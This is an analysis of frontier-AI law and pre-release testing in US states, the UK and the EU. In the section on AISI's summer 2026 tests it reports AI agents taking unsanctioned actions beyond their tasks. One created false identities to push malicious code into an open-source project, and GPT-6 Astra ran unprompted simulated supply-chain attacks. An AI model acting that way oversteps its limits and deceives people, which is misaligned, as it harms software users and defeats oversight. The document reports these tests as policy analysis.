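The most ambitious request comes from Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who asked a court for a temporary injunction barring OpenAI from developing frontier models unless an outside party oversees the work, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a judge granted it, a state court would be restricting frontier model development under general law rather than a statute on AI testing. Judges tend to be cautious about such orders before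 trial, particularly when they would have to supervise highly technical work.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, and must write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

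The framework has to explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside evaluators, and how its risk assessments affect decisions to deploy a model. SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds but can penalize them for violating those thresholds.

A developer must also publish a report on each new model before or at deployment, and a large developer must include a summary of its risk assessments. Because the report can come out on launch day, outsiders may have no time to object before launch.

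SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not misstate how well they comply with their frameworks. PolicyRisk notes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Legislators added that exception when they amended the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. They also removed assessments of models used only internally from the public reports. Developers now send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency services office, which keeps them confidential.

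New York's RAISE Act was much stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. It would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that made it similar to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on deployment and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a similar ban.

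| Question | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties? | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Essentially the same developers |
| What must they publish by release? | A safety framework and a report on the new model | Much the same |
| Must an outsider audit them? | No | No |
| Can breach of their own framework bring a penalty? | Yes | Yes |
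| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who enforces the law? | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |
| When does it start? | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Must a government test the model? | No | No |
| Does the law give officials a power to stop a release? | No | No |

According to Crowell & Moring, Illinois stands out among the states for requiring safety audits, introduced by its SB 315, as well as the transparency plans and incident reports that other states also ask for. An auditor can compare a company's framework with its conduct without waiting for a whistleblower or a leak, which makes a breach easier to discover. But an audit completed after a launch can't delay that launch.

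California's 2026 laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a validation process for AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. That could help with a weakness in the White House accord, which requires an "independent" auditor but sets no test of independence. A validated auditor's opinion should carry more weight with a court or an insurer, although validation alone gives the auditor no authority over a release.

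### A developer breaks its own framework

Suppose that in March 2027 a large developer's published framework says, "We will not release a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen." CAISI tests the company's new model and concludes that it gives such help even with its safeguards on. The company's biologists disagree, and the company releases the model on schedule.

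In California, the attorney general would have to prove that the company failed to follow its framework. The company's best defence would be that the framework doesn't let CAISI decide whether the model gives substantial help to a novice. If the sentence had continued "as determined by our own assessment", the company might have complied with its exact wording. Without those words, a court would have to decide the question, and CAISI's result would be strong evidence that the model does give such help. A promise to withhold any model that fails a named government test would be much easier to enforce.

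The company could also change the framework before the launch. SB 53 lets a developer make a material change as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company could perhaps weaken the sentence on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change three weeks later. If it told customers in the meantime that it was following the old version, it would be making a misleading statement.

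The attorney general could also treat the launch-day report as a separate violation if the company wrote that testing had found no serious biological danger and left out CAISI's conclusion. The good-faith exception might protect the company if its biologists had sound reasons for their view, but this would be much less likely if managers had ignored the biologists as well as CAISI.

New York could bring a very similar case, because its law would have been in force for more than two months. If each state proved a single violation, the combined maximum penalty would be $2 million. The company would earn that in less than ten hours at the invented figure of $5 million a day from the earlier examples. Neither law explicitly provides for counting each day of an early launch as a separate violation. If courts did so for a launch 30 days early, the maximum would be $30 million in California and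 $88 million in New York. The company would earn $150 million in those 30 days, which is $32 million more than the combined penalties.

Illinois' audit requirement would mainly help expose the breach, and the auditor's report could serve as evidence elsewhere. SB 813 and AB 1405 would probably matter only if the company had relied on an auditor whose standing was in doubt.

The FTC would have a good deception case, because the promise was specific and was still on the company's website at launch. For a first offence, though, the FTC would most likely get an order about future claims rather than a fine. The White House accord would add little to the case, since it contains no risk threshold for the company to break.

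The original New York text would have made a much bigger difference, because the attorney general could have argued that the release itself was illegal, whatever the company's framework contained. The company couldn't have avoided that claim by rewriting its promise.

Each of these cases also depends on someone outside the company learning about the test. CAISI no longer publishes its assessments, and a state court generally can't force a federal agency to hand over documents, so state investigators would have to get the result from the developer. California's attorney general has already used that route in the Hugging Face case by serving an investigative subpoena on OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. If CAISI's conclusion rested on classified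 information, though, the developer might not have all of it either.

The company would face its greatest financial risk if someone later used the model to cause mass harm. Victims could sue for negligence, and their lawyers would show the jury both the company's promise and the government's warning. Arnold & Porter point out that voluntary standards can shape what courts consider reasonable care, even for companies that never signed them. Damages for a major disaster could run to billions of dollars, a stronger deterrent than a $1 million fine. But a company that thinks a disaster is unlikely may give those damages little weight, and some companies would go bankrupt before paying in full.

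These laws also give developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because a company that promises to stop at a clear threshold risks penalties that it can avoid with less specific language. SB 53 limits this incentive somewhat by requiring every large developer to address the same list of subjects, and a visibly evasive framework may reduce trust in the company. A cautious lawyer would still advise the company to leave itself room for judgment.

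### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI, but so far it has not removed these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't cancel a state law by itself. The department would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

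The White House (2026) has also proposed a national policy framework for AI, which Congress has not enacted. As of 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal restrictions should override state ones, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January. A reworked version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the leading bills, would override only state laws that are less strict than its own rules.

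If Congress overrode the state laws on frontier models, developers would no longer face the most direct penalty for breaking their own frameworks. The general consumer protection laws used in the suits against OpenAI might well still apply, depending on how Congress worded the override.

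## The United Kingdom: testing without a statute

No British law requires a developer to give the AI Security Institute (AISI) a model to test, to wait for the results, or to fix the problems it finds. AISI has still tested many of the most capable models before release because their developers agreed. This voluntary arrangement failed in September 2026 for an important model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Two parliamentary committees have since called for legislation.

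### Bletchley and the first dispute over access

British pre-release testing goes back to an AI safety summit the government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Two documents from the summit deal with testing, and neither binds developers.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which assigns developers of the most powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. No company signed it, and it sets out no procedure. A separate chair's statement came from a session between a smaller group of governments and developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It records a shared plan to test new models before and after release, but it is only the host's summary of the meeting and sets no deadline for handing over a model or penalty for withholding one.

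In AISI's founding paper, published the same month, the UK government was careful not to overstate what companies had promised. Leading developers had pledged "priority access" to AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the paper says the government "will seek" the same for the new institute. It also mentions processes, still under development, for companies to respond to AISI's findings by "taking action where governments identify potential risks". Officials hoped to build these processes, but no company had committed to them.

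The first dispute came within months. Politico reported in spring 2024 that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, and the House of Commons science committee took up the complaint in May. According to Computer Weekly, the committee was concerned because companies had voluntarily agreed to this testing at Bletchley. UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance* reports that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused and give the reason. The committee's own statement, published on Wired-Gov, refers only to "suggestions" that AISI lacked access, so the MPs had apparently not confirmed the story. The Bletchley chair's statement was also loose enough that a company could deny breaking any promise.

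At a second summit, in Seoul that May, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This was a much stronger commitment than anything in the Bletchley documents, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its model stays below them. Access had improved by the end of 2024, when AISI and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

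### What AISI can and cannot require

AISI is a government office with no statute of its own and no legal existence separate from the ministers it works for. Its powers have not changed since it was founded, although its parent department may have. Ministers have reorganised government departments in that time, and by November 2026 there was a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

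A British minister can sign a contract without special permission from Parliament, so the government could make a binding testing agreement with a waiting clause if a developer agreed. It doesn't appear to have done so. It has published some memoranda with developers, including one with OpenAI from July 2025 that is not legally binding by its own terms. That memorandum is mostly about investment and public services, and covers AISI's work only in general terms. The signed text of Microsoft's May 2026 agreement with AISI does not seem to be public.

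The UK government says AISI gets models before deployment under voluntary agreements (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through this work but point out that the work relies on the companies' goodwill.

Developers also have no duty to wait for AISI's results before releasing a model. According to the founding paper, AISI's evaluations are not a pass/fail test and set no conditions for deployment.

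AISI cannot order changes to a model, although developers often make them. Davies, a computer scientist at the institute, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that AISI usually shares its results with the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so a power to hold back models with such gaps would have applied to all of them.

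Neither AISI nor any other British body that deals specifically with frontier models has the power to block a model's release. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British law. The committee also notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's.

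### Could an existing law stop a release?

The US Commerce Department stopped Claude Fable 5 with a law that Congress had not written for AI models, so British ministers might look for an existing law to use in the same way. Suppose an American company is about to offer British customers a hosted model, and AISI concludes that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Four laws look relevant.

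The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or unwind a deal that gives someone control of a company or an asset, if the deal threatens national security. Assets include ideas, information and techniques, and so very probably model weights. A licence can be enough to give control. In 2022, ministers used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They could also stop a developer from licensing its weights to a hostile buyer if the weights had a sufficient connection to the UK.

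But a developer that launches its own model isn't acquiring anything, and it would be hard to argue that a customer who pays for answers from a hosted model gains control of it. An open-weight release is a closer case, because everyone who downloads the model gets a licence to use an asset. Even if the Act applied, ministers could hardly review thousands of downloads one at a time.

The Online Safety Act 2023 has stronger remedies. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and in serious cases can ask a court to block a service in the UK. The Act covers search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content. It also covers some chatbots, because they search the web or let users share what they make. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after X's chatbot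 Grok produced sexualised images of real people. In February ministers promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to chatbots generally.

This Act could force a company to filter certain answers, since instructions for a weapon may be illegal content in some circumstances. But it doesn't require the company to prove before launch that its model is safe, and an AISI finding about what a model could do would not by itself show a breach.

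Data protection law applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the UK, and the regulator can order them to stop processing personal data. Such an order could force a company to switch off a chatbot for UK users. In October 2023 the regulator sent the social media company Snap a preliminary version of such an order over its My AI chatbot, then closed the case after Snap revised its risk assessment.

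The same law comes close to imposing a waiting period. If a company's own assessment finds that its use of personal data poses a high risk to people, and the company can't reduce that risk, it must consult the regulator before it starts using the data. The regulator has up to eight weeks to respond, or fourteen in complex cases. But the risk has to come from the use of personal data, so a model that gives dangerous advice about pathogens would not trigger this duty.

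Export controls let ministers require a licence before someone sends sensitive technology out of the UK, but they are of little use against a model that an American company builds and runs in the United States. Google DeepMind is the main exception among the leading developers because it is headquartered in London, and sending weights from there to California would be an export. Even so, an export order would restrict only transfers abroad, and DeepMind could still offer the model in the UK. British law also has no general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule.

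None of the four laws would let ministers stop the imagined launch because of AISI's findings. Ministers could ask the company to wait, or look for a separate breach involving personal data or illegal content.

In November 2025, ministers announced provisions on child abuse imagery as an addition to the Crime and Policing Bill. Making such images is a crime in the UK even if the only aim is to test whether a model will produce them, so responsible testers risked prosecution. The provisions let the government authorise developers and child-protection organisations to run these tests under set conditions. They protect testers who already have access to a model, but they don't let anyone demand access.

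### AISI's tests in the summer of 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran 122 cybersecurity tests of AI agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and AISI identified no real-world harm.

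AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to find out the most the models could do. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave for ordinary customers. They also came after both companies had released their models.

AISI tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, before its release, and The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Astra carried out such attacks, unprompted, on targets outside its assigned task in almost three runs out of ten. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in about one run out of sixteen. The targets were all simulated, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers were again switched off.

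The public learned of these findings on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI may have known much earlier, because AISI normally shares results with the developer. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said in early September that AISI had tested Astra "only last week", according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, so testing may have continued almost until launch. There is no public evidence that the findings delayed the release or changed the model. OpenAI could reasonably argue that customers get a version with the classifiers on, but a tendency to go beyond the task is much harder to repair than the two software flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

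### The Mythos 5.1 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved partners only. AISI was not among them, and IT Pro describes this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that AISI had been able to test both Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

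Anthropic said in its announcement that the new model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. Anthropic did not tell AISI why it was withholding the model, according to Bloomberg reporting carried in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter that month that the institute did not have access. The institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

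Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, describes concern in AISI and among British national security officials that Anthropic's refusal to give Britain access to its new model was the start of a trend. Some officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but had no confirmation.

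On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, headed by Sean Cairncross. A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners got the models, and also gave the reason "Because they're American companies." A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, as did OpenAI to Bloomberg.

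The American official also claimed that the US had followed this policy with every new frontier model. AISI had early access to Astra, so the claim can be true only if US testers had gone first. Kelly counted two refusals by Anthropic, but Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI is known to have missed.

The timing and Anthropic's reference to working with the US government suggest that the White House's request explains the decision on Mythos 5.1, but no party has confirmed this. The reports disagree on how firm the request was. Politico described a request, while Bloomberg later described a policy that required White House approval.

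No one has identified a legal basis for the request. Anthropic still had a strong reason to comply, because Commerce had lifted its June export order on terms that let it restore the restrictions if circumstances changed. Many of AISI's testers are presumably foreign nationals under US law, and the order had stopped that kind of access to a Mythos model.

On 12 October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, the Telegraph had reported that the White House reversed its position after Narayan lobbied for access. Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles had helped the talks between ministers and technology executives.

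Access has therefore resumed for at least one model, Google's Argon, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not name either company's models, and nobody appears to have confirmed that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. When reporters asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

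### The argument over legislation

The Labour Party won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* noted that the government was drafting a bill on public safety risks from frontier AI, but the government did not introduce one. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one peer complained that "wait and see" had led only to "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

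Narayan made the government's case for the voluntary system in evidence to Parliament on 8 July. He said AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, and he accepted that legislation might eventually become part of the government's approach. eWEEK reported this on 6 August as keeping compulsory testing possible. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, he has described to the House of Commons a policy of building expertise in AISI, developing a wider AI assurance industry, and regulating AI "at the point of use". Under that policy, a medical regulator, for instance, would deal with a model used in hospitals, but no regulator would be responsible for the model itself.

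Eight weeks later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI, which considerably weakened the argument that AISI already had the models. On 7 September the government published an update on its AI policy that listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

MPs also had trouble getting answers from AISI. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete on 7 September requesting an urgent meeting, because AISI had taken almost two months to confirm an earlier request. The committee, renamed after departments were reorganised, opened an inquiry on 13 October with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Representatives of four developers and AISI followed, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry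 into AI security risks* (2026).

Its 18 November report, *Guardrails for growth*, called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. AISI would continue to provide technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could demand independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks the developer could not control.

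Keeping the regulator separate from AISI makes sense. Developers have given AISI unreleased safeguards and internal policy documents, and they would probably share less if the same office could ban their products. But a separate regulator would need either its own experts or quick access to AISI's findings, so that it has the evidence in time to decide whether to delay a launch.

*Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, an essay by the Substack writer oliritchie, disputes the claim that AISI makes such a law unnecessary. It argues that the institute can advise a developer on how to reduce a serious risk but has no power to respond if the developer does nothing. The government can fairly reply that no developer is publicly known to have ignored such advice, but it can't make the same defence about access, which AISI has already lost once.

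Prime Minister Andy Burnham has put more emphasis on an international agreement. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and that the UK would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The compact would include independent checks on how developers manage risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and that he has asked companies to be transparent and work with AISI. As of early December, the government does not appear to have published a bill or a consultation on compulsory testing. By convention, it should reply to the Commons committee within two months, by mid-January 2027.

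A British statute might not have got AISI access to Mythos 5.1. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies outside UK jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. The simplest way around this is to regulate any model offered to British customers, since companies that sell in the UK have to follow its laws. But Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a duty that began with a British launch would not have applied. Parliament could instead impose the duty on any developer that does business in the UK, wherever it releases the model. If the US government then used export controls to forbid sharing that model with foreigners, the developer could not obey both countries, and it might well give up its British business rather than break US law.

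## The European Union: powers to restrict or withdraw a model

The European Union already has most of the powers that British MPs want to give a new regulator and that no British body holds today. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a frontier model, evaluate it, and have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the Act has no general requirement for approval before launch. A developer assesses its own model, decides when to launch it and is accountable for that decision afterwards.

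EU merger law requires large companies to notify the Commission of a planned merger and wait for clearance before completing it. Clearance takes up to 25 working days in simple cases. The AI Act also requires notification, but it doesn't bar developers from releasing a model in the meantime.

### What a developer must do before launch

The strictest duties cover systemic-risk models, which are general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

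According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the notice should usually arrive before training ends. The Commission says in an FAQ that it expects providers to contact it once they know they are developing such a model. The notice only has to show that the model meets the condition, so it need not include test results. The developer could launch the model the day after sending it.

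Article 55 of the Act then sets four duties for these models:

1. Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to find its weaknesses.
2. Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's development.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
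4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

None of these provisions requires a developer to give a government early access to a model or to accept CAISI's or AISI's conclusions about it. Still, a developer that ignored a serious warning from either body would struggle to show that it had assessed and mitigated the risk. European law could therefore give a voluntary test some legal weight that it lacks in the country where it was done.

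The four duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply.

### What the code of practice adds

Article 55 gives little detail, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025, that describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet all its duties under the Act and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means.

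The code's safety and security chapter comes closer to a promise to act on test results than anything in the Act. A signatory sets written criteria in advance for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It can proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under those criteria. Otherwise, it has to add safeguards or hold the model back. As with the Seoul promises of 2024, the company both writes the criteria and applies them.

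The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators, who have no veto. It makes exceptions for models about as safe as one already assessed and for companies that search early but find nobody qualified.

Signatories send the AI Office a safety and security report on each new model. The report describes the tests and explains why the company considers the risks acceptable. It is due by the time the model goes on the EU market. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The AI Office doesn't approve the report, and it may see the test results for the first time on launch day.

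The code also sets deadlines for the reports that the Act requires "without undue delay". A signatory has five days to make its first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among the signatories. PPC Land reported that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and that Meta refused to sign.

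A company that breaks the code is not automatically fined, since the code is only one way to comply. But if a company promised to hold back unacceptable models and then released one, the Commission would have strong evidence that it had breached Article 55 itself.

### From a question to a recall

The Commission can use its powers in roughly ascending order, with a higher bar for some steps than for others.

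| Step | What the Commission needs first | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | A need for the information to assess compliance, or a justified request from its Scientific Panel | Supply documents and answers by a set date |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Too little information from earlier requests, or a systemic risk to investigate | Give access to the model |
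| Mitigation measures (Article 93) | An evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at EU level | Reduce the risk |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | A case that the measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Limit or end supply in the EU, or take the model out of use there |

An information request does not require suspicion of wrongdoing. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for misleading answers.

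The AI Office consults the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. The Commission can then request access through an API or other technical means, "including source code" (European Commission, *Article 92*), and appoint independent experts to do the testing. A warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts, is one expected trigger for an evaluation, but the Commission can also start one without a warning.

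Before taking any of these steps, the AI Office can choose to open a structured dialogue with the developer. In its FAQ, the Commission calls technical talks about compliance a "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough.

The developer of a systemic-risk model can also use a dialogue with the Commission to offer commitments to reduce a risk. The Commission can then make them binding by decision and close the matter, according to its *Article 93* page. A developer might, for example, commit to keeping its next model off the EU market until outside testers had finished. Most voluntary testing agreements don't require developers to wait, but the Commission could make such a commitment binding on a single company without new legislation. The Act doesn't list breaking a commitment as a separate ground for a fine, although the Commission could probably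 treat it as an infringement of the Act.

Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can request mitigation measures, but does not repeat that requirement for restriction, withdrawal or recall. On a literal reading, the Commission could remove a model from the market with less evidence than it needs to request a better filter. EU courts would be unlikely to allow this, because a general principle of EU law requires measures to be proportionate. In practice the Commission would want an evaluation, or equally strong evidence from elsewhere, before it tried to remove a major model.

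### A request backed by a fine

These measures are mandatory, although Article 93 says the Commission may "request" them. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists failure to comply with a requested measure among the grounds for a fine, along with withholding information, refusing access for an evaluation and breaching the Act's duties in general. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

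The word does reflect a practical limit, since the developer has to carry out the measure itself. If it refuses, the Commission's remedy under these articles is a fine. The AI Act has no prison penalty like the one the US Commerce Department could threaten Anthropic's managers with in June.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to developers with a turnover above €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. For one with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. The Commission can set a lower fine, and it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

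Fines this large could change a large company's decision. In the earlier invented example, a developer earned $5 million a day from a model. If a fifth of that came from Europe, ignoring a European restriction for a year would bring in $365 million, well below the €600 million maximum fine for the larger company. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

It is less clear what happens if a developer pays the fine but still refuses to comply. Article 101 lists only ordinary fines among the Commission's powers. It mentions a "periodic penalty payment", which grows each day until a company complies, but only in a sentence about how to set amounts. The Commission could presumably open a second case over the continued refusal.

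### How the courts review these decisions

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The developer can then challenge a fine in the EU courts, which have unlimited jurisdiction over it and can cancel, reduce or increase it.

Article 101 gives the courts this full control only over fines. To overturn a restriction, a developer would bring an ordinary action for annulment under the EU treaties, normally within about two months. The judges would check whether the Commission had the power to act, followed the procedure and had adequate evidence. The Commission might object that a "request" isn't a decision anyone can challenge. This would probably fail, because EU courts look at whether a measure has binding effects, and a company that faces a fine for refusing is bound in the ordinary sense.

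A legal challenge doesn't automatically suspend the measure. The developer would have to ask for a suspension and show urgency and a plausible case. It would still have much better access to a judge than Anthropic had in June, when US law exempted the export order from most ordinary judicial review.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began. It did not change the powers over frontier models. The Commission's online edition of the Act marks every passage that the Omnibus added or altered, and it marks nothing in Articles 52, 91, 92, 93 and 101. The best-known change delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the National Law Review, those duties now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

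The AI Office also has powers over finished products. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office alone supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT. Article 75a, which was added to the 2024 Act later, lets the Office inspect a provider's premises and interview people there. An inspection could reveal how managers responded to a bad test result, which the Office couldn't learn by prompting the model. But the power applies to AI systems, and a company could argue that a model still in training isn't part of one.

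### Can the Commission act before launch?

Whether the EU can restrict or withdraw a model depends mostly on what counts as being on the market. A company makes a model available when it supplies it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of business, even free of charge (Springlex's annotated copy of the Act, *Article 93 Power to request measures*). A preview for a few European customers could therefore count.

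Two provisions of the EU AI Act seem to exempt unreleased models from these powers. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose model, and that Article 2(8) excludes them from the scope of the Act. The Act also defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market.

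Other parts of the Act make sense only if some of its rules apply before a model's release. Developers must notify the Commission of a model once they know it will qualify, which can be months before release. Article 55 covers risks that stem from development, and the Act's preamble calls for evaluation before a model first goes on the market.

The Commission relies on this second group of provisions. Its guidelines of July 2025 treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, the first and most expensive stage of training. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the guidelines aren't binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission maintains that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk runs from the start of pre-training until the model is retired.

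Commission officials have made a narrower claim about enforcement. One told Euronews that the Commission "won't enforce in the testing phase" unless a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier similarly said the law could apply from the testing phase if a provider lost control of a model in a way that affected the EU's internal market, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an October AFP story in The New Indian Express.

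Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, have warned that the rules don't cover the testing phase. Their view carries some weight because Benifei wants tough enforcement and would gain from claiming that the law already allows it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares there was no clear consensus.

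Scannell's argument about escapes is the stronger one. The Act's duties depend on whether a company supplies a model to the market, and an agent that breaks into a European customer's account hasn't been supplied to anyone. The Commission could cite Article 2(8), which doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials of a system outside the laboratory and doesn't fit an accidental breakout well.

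The Commission has a stronger legal case once a model has been launched, because the developer then undoubtedly owes the duties in Article 55. The AI Office can ask how the developer dealt with risks during development. The exclusion for research would protect the developer much less at that stage, because the AI Office would be checking whether it had done the work the Act requires for a model now on the market.

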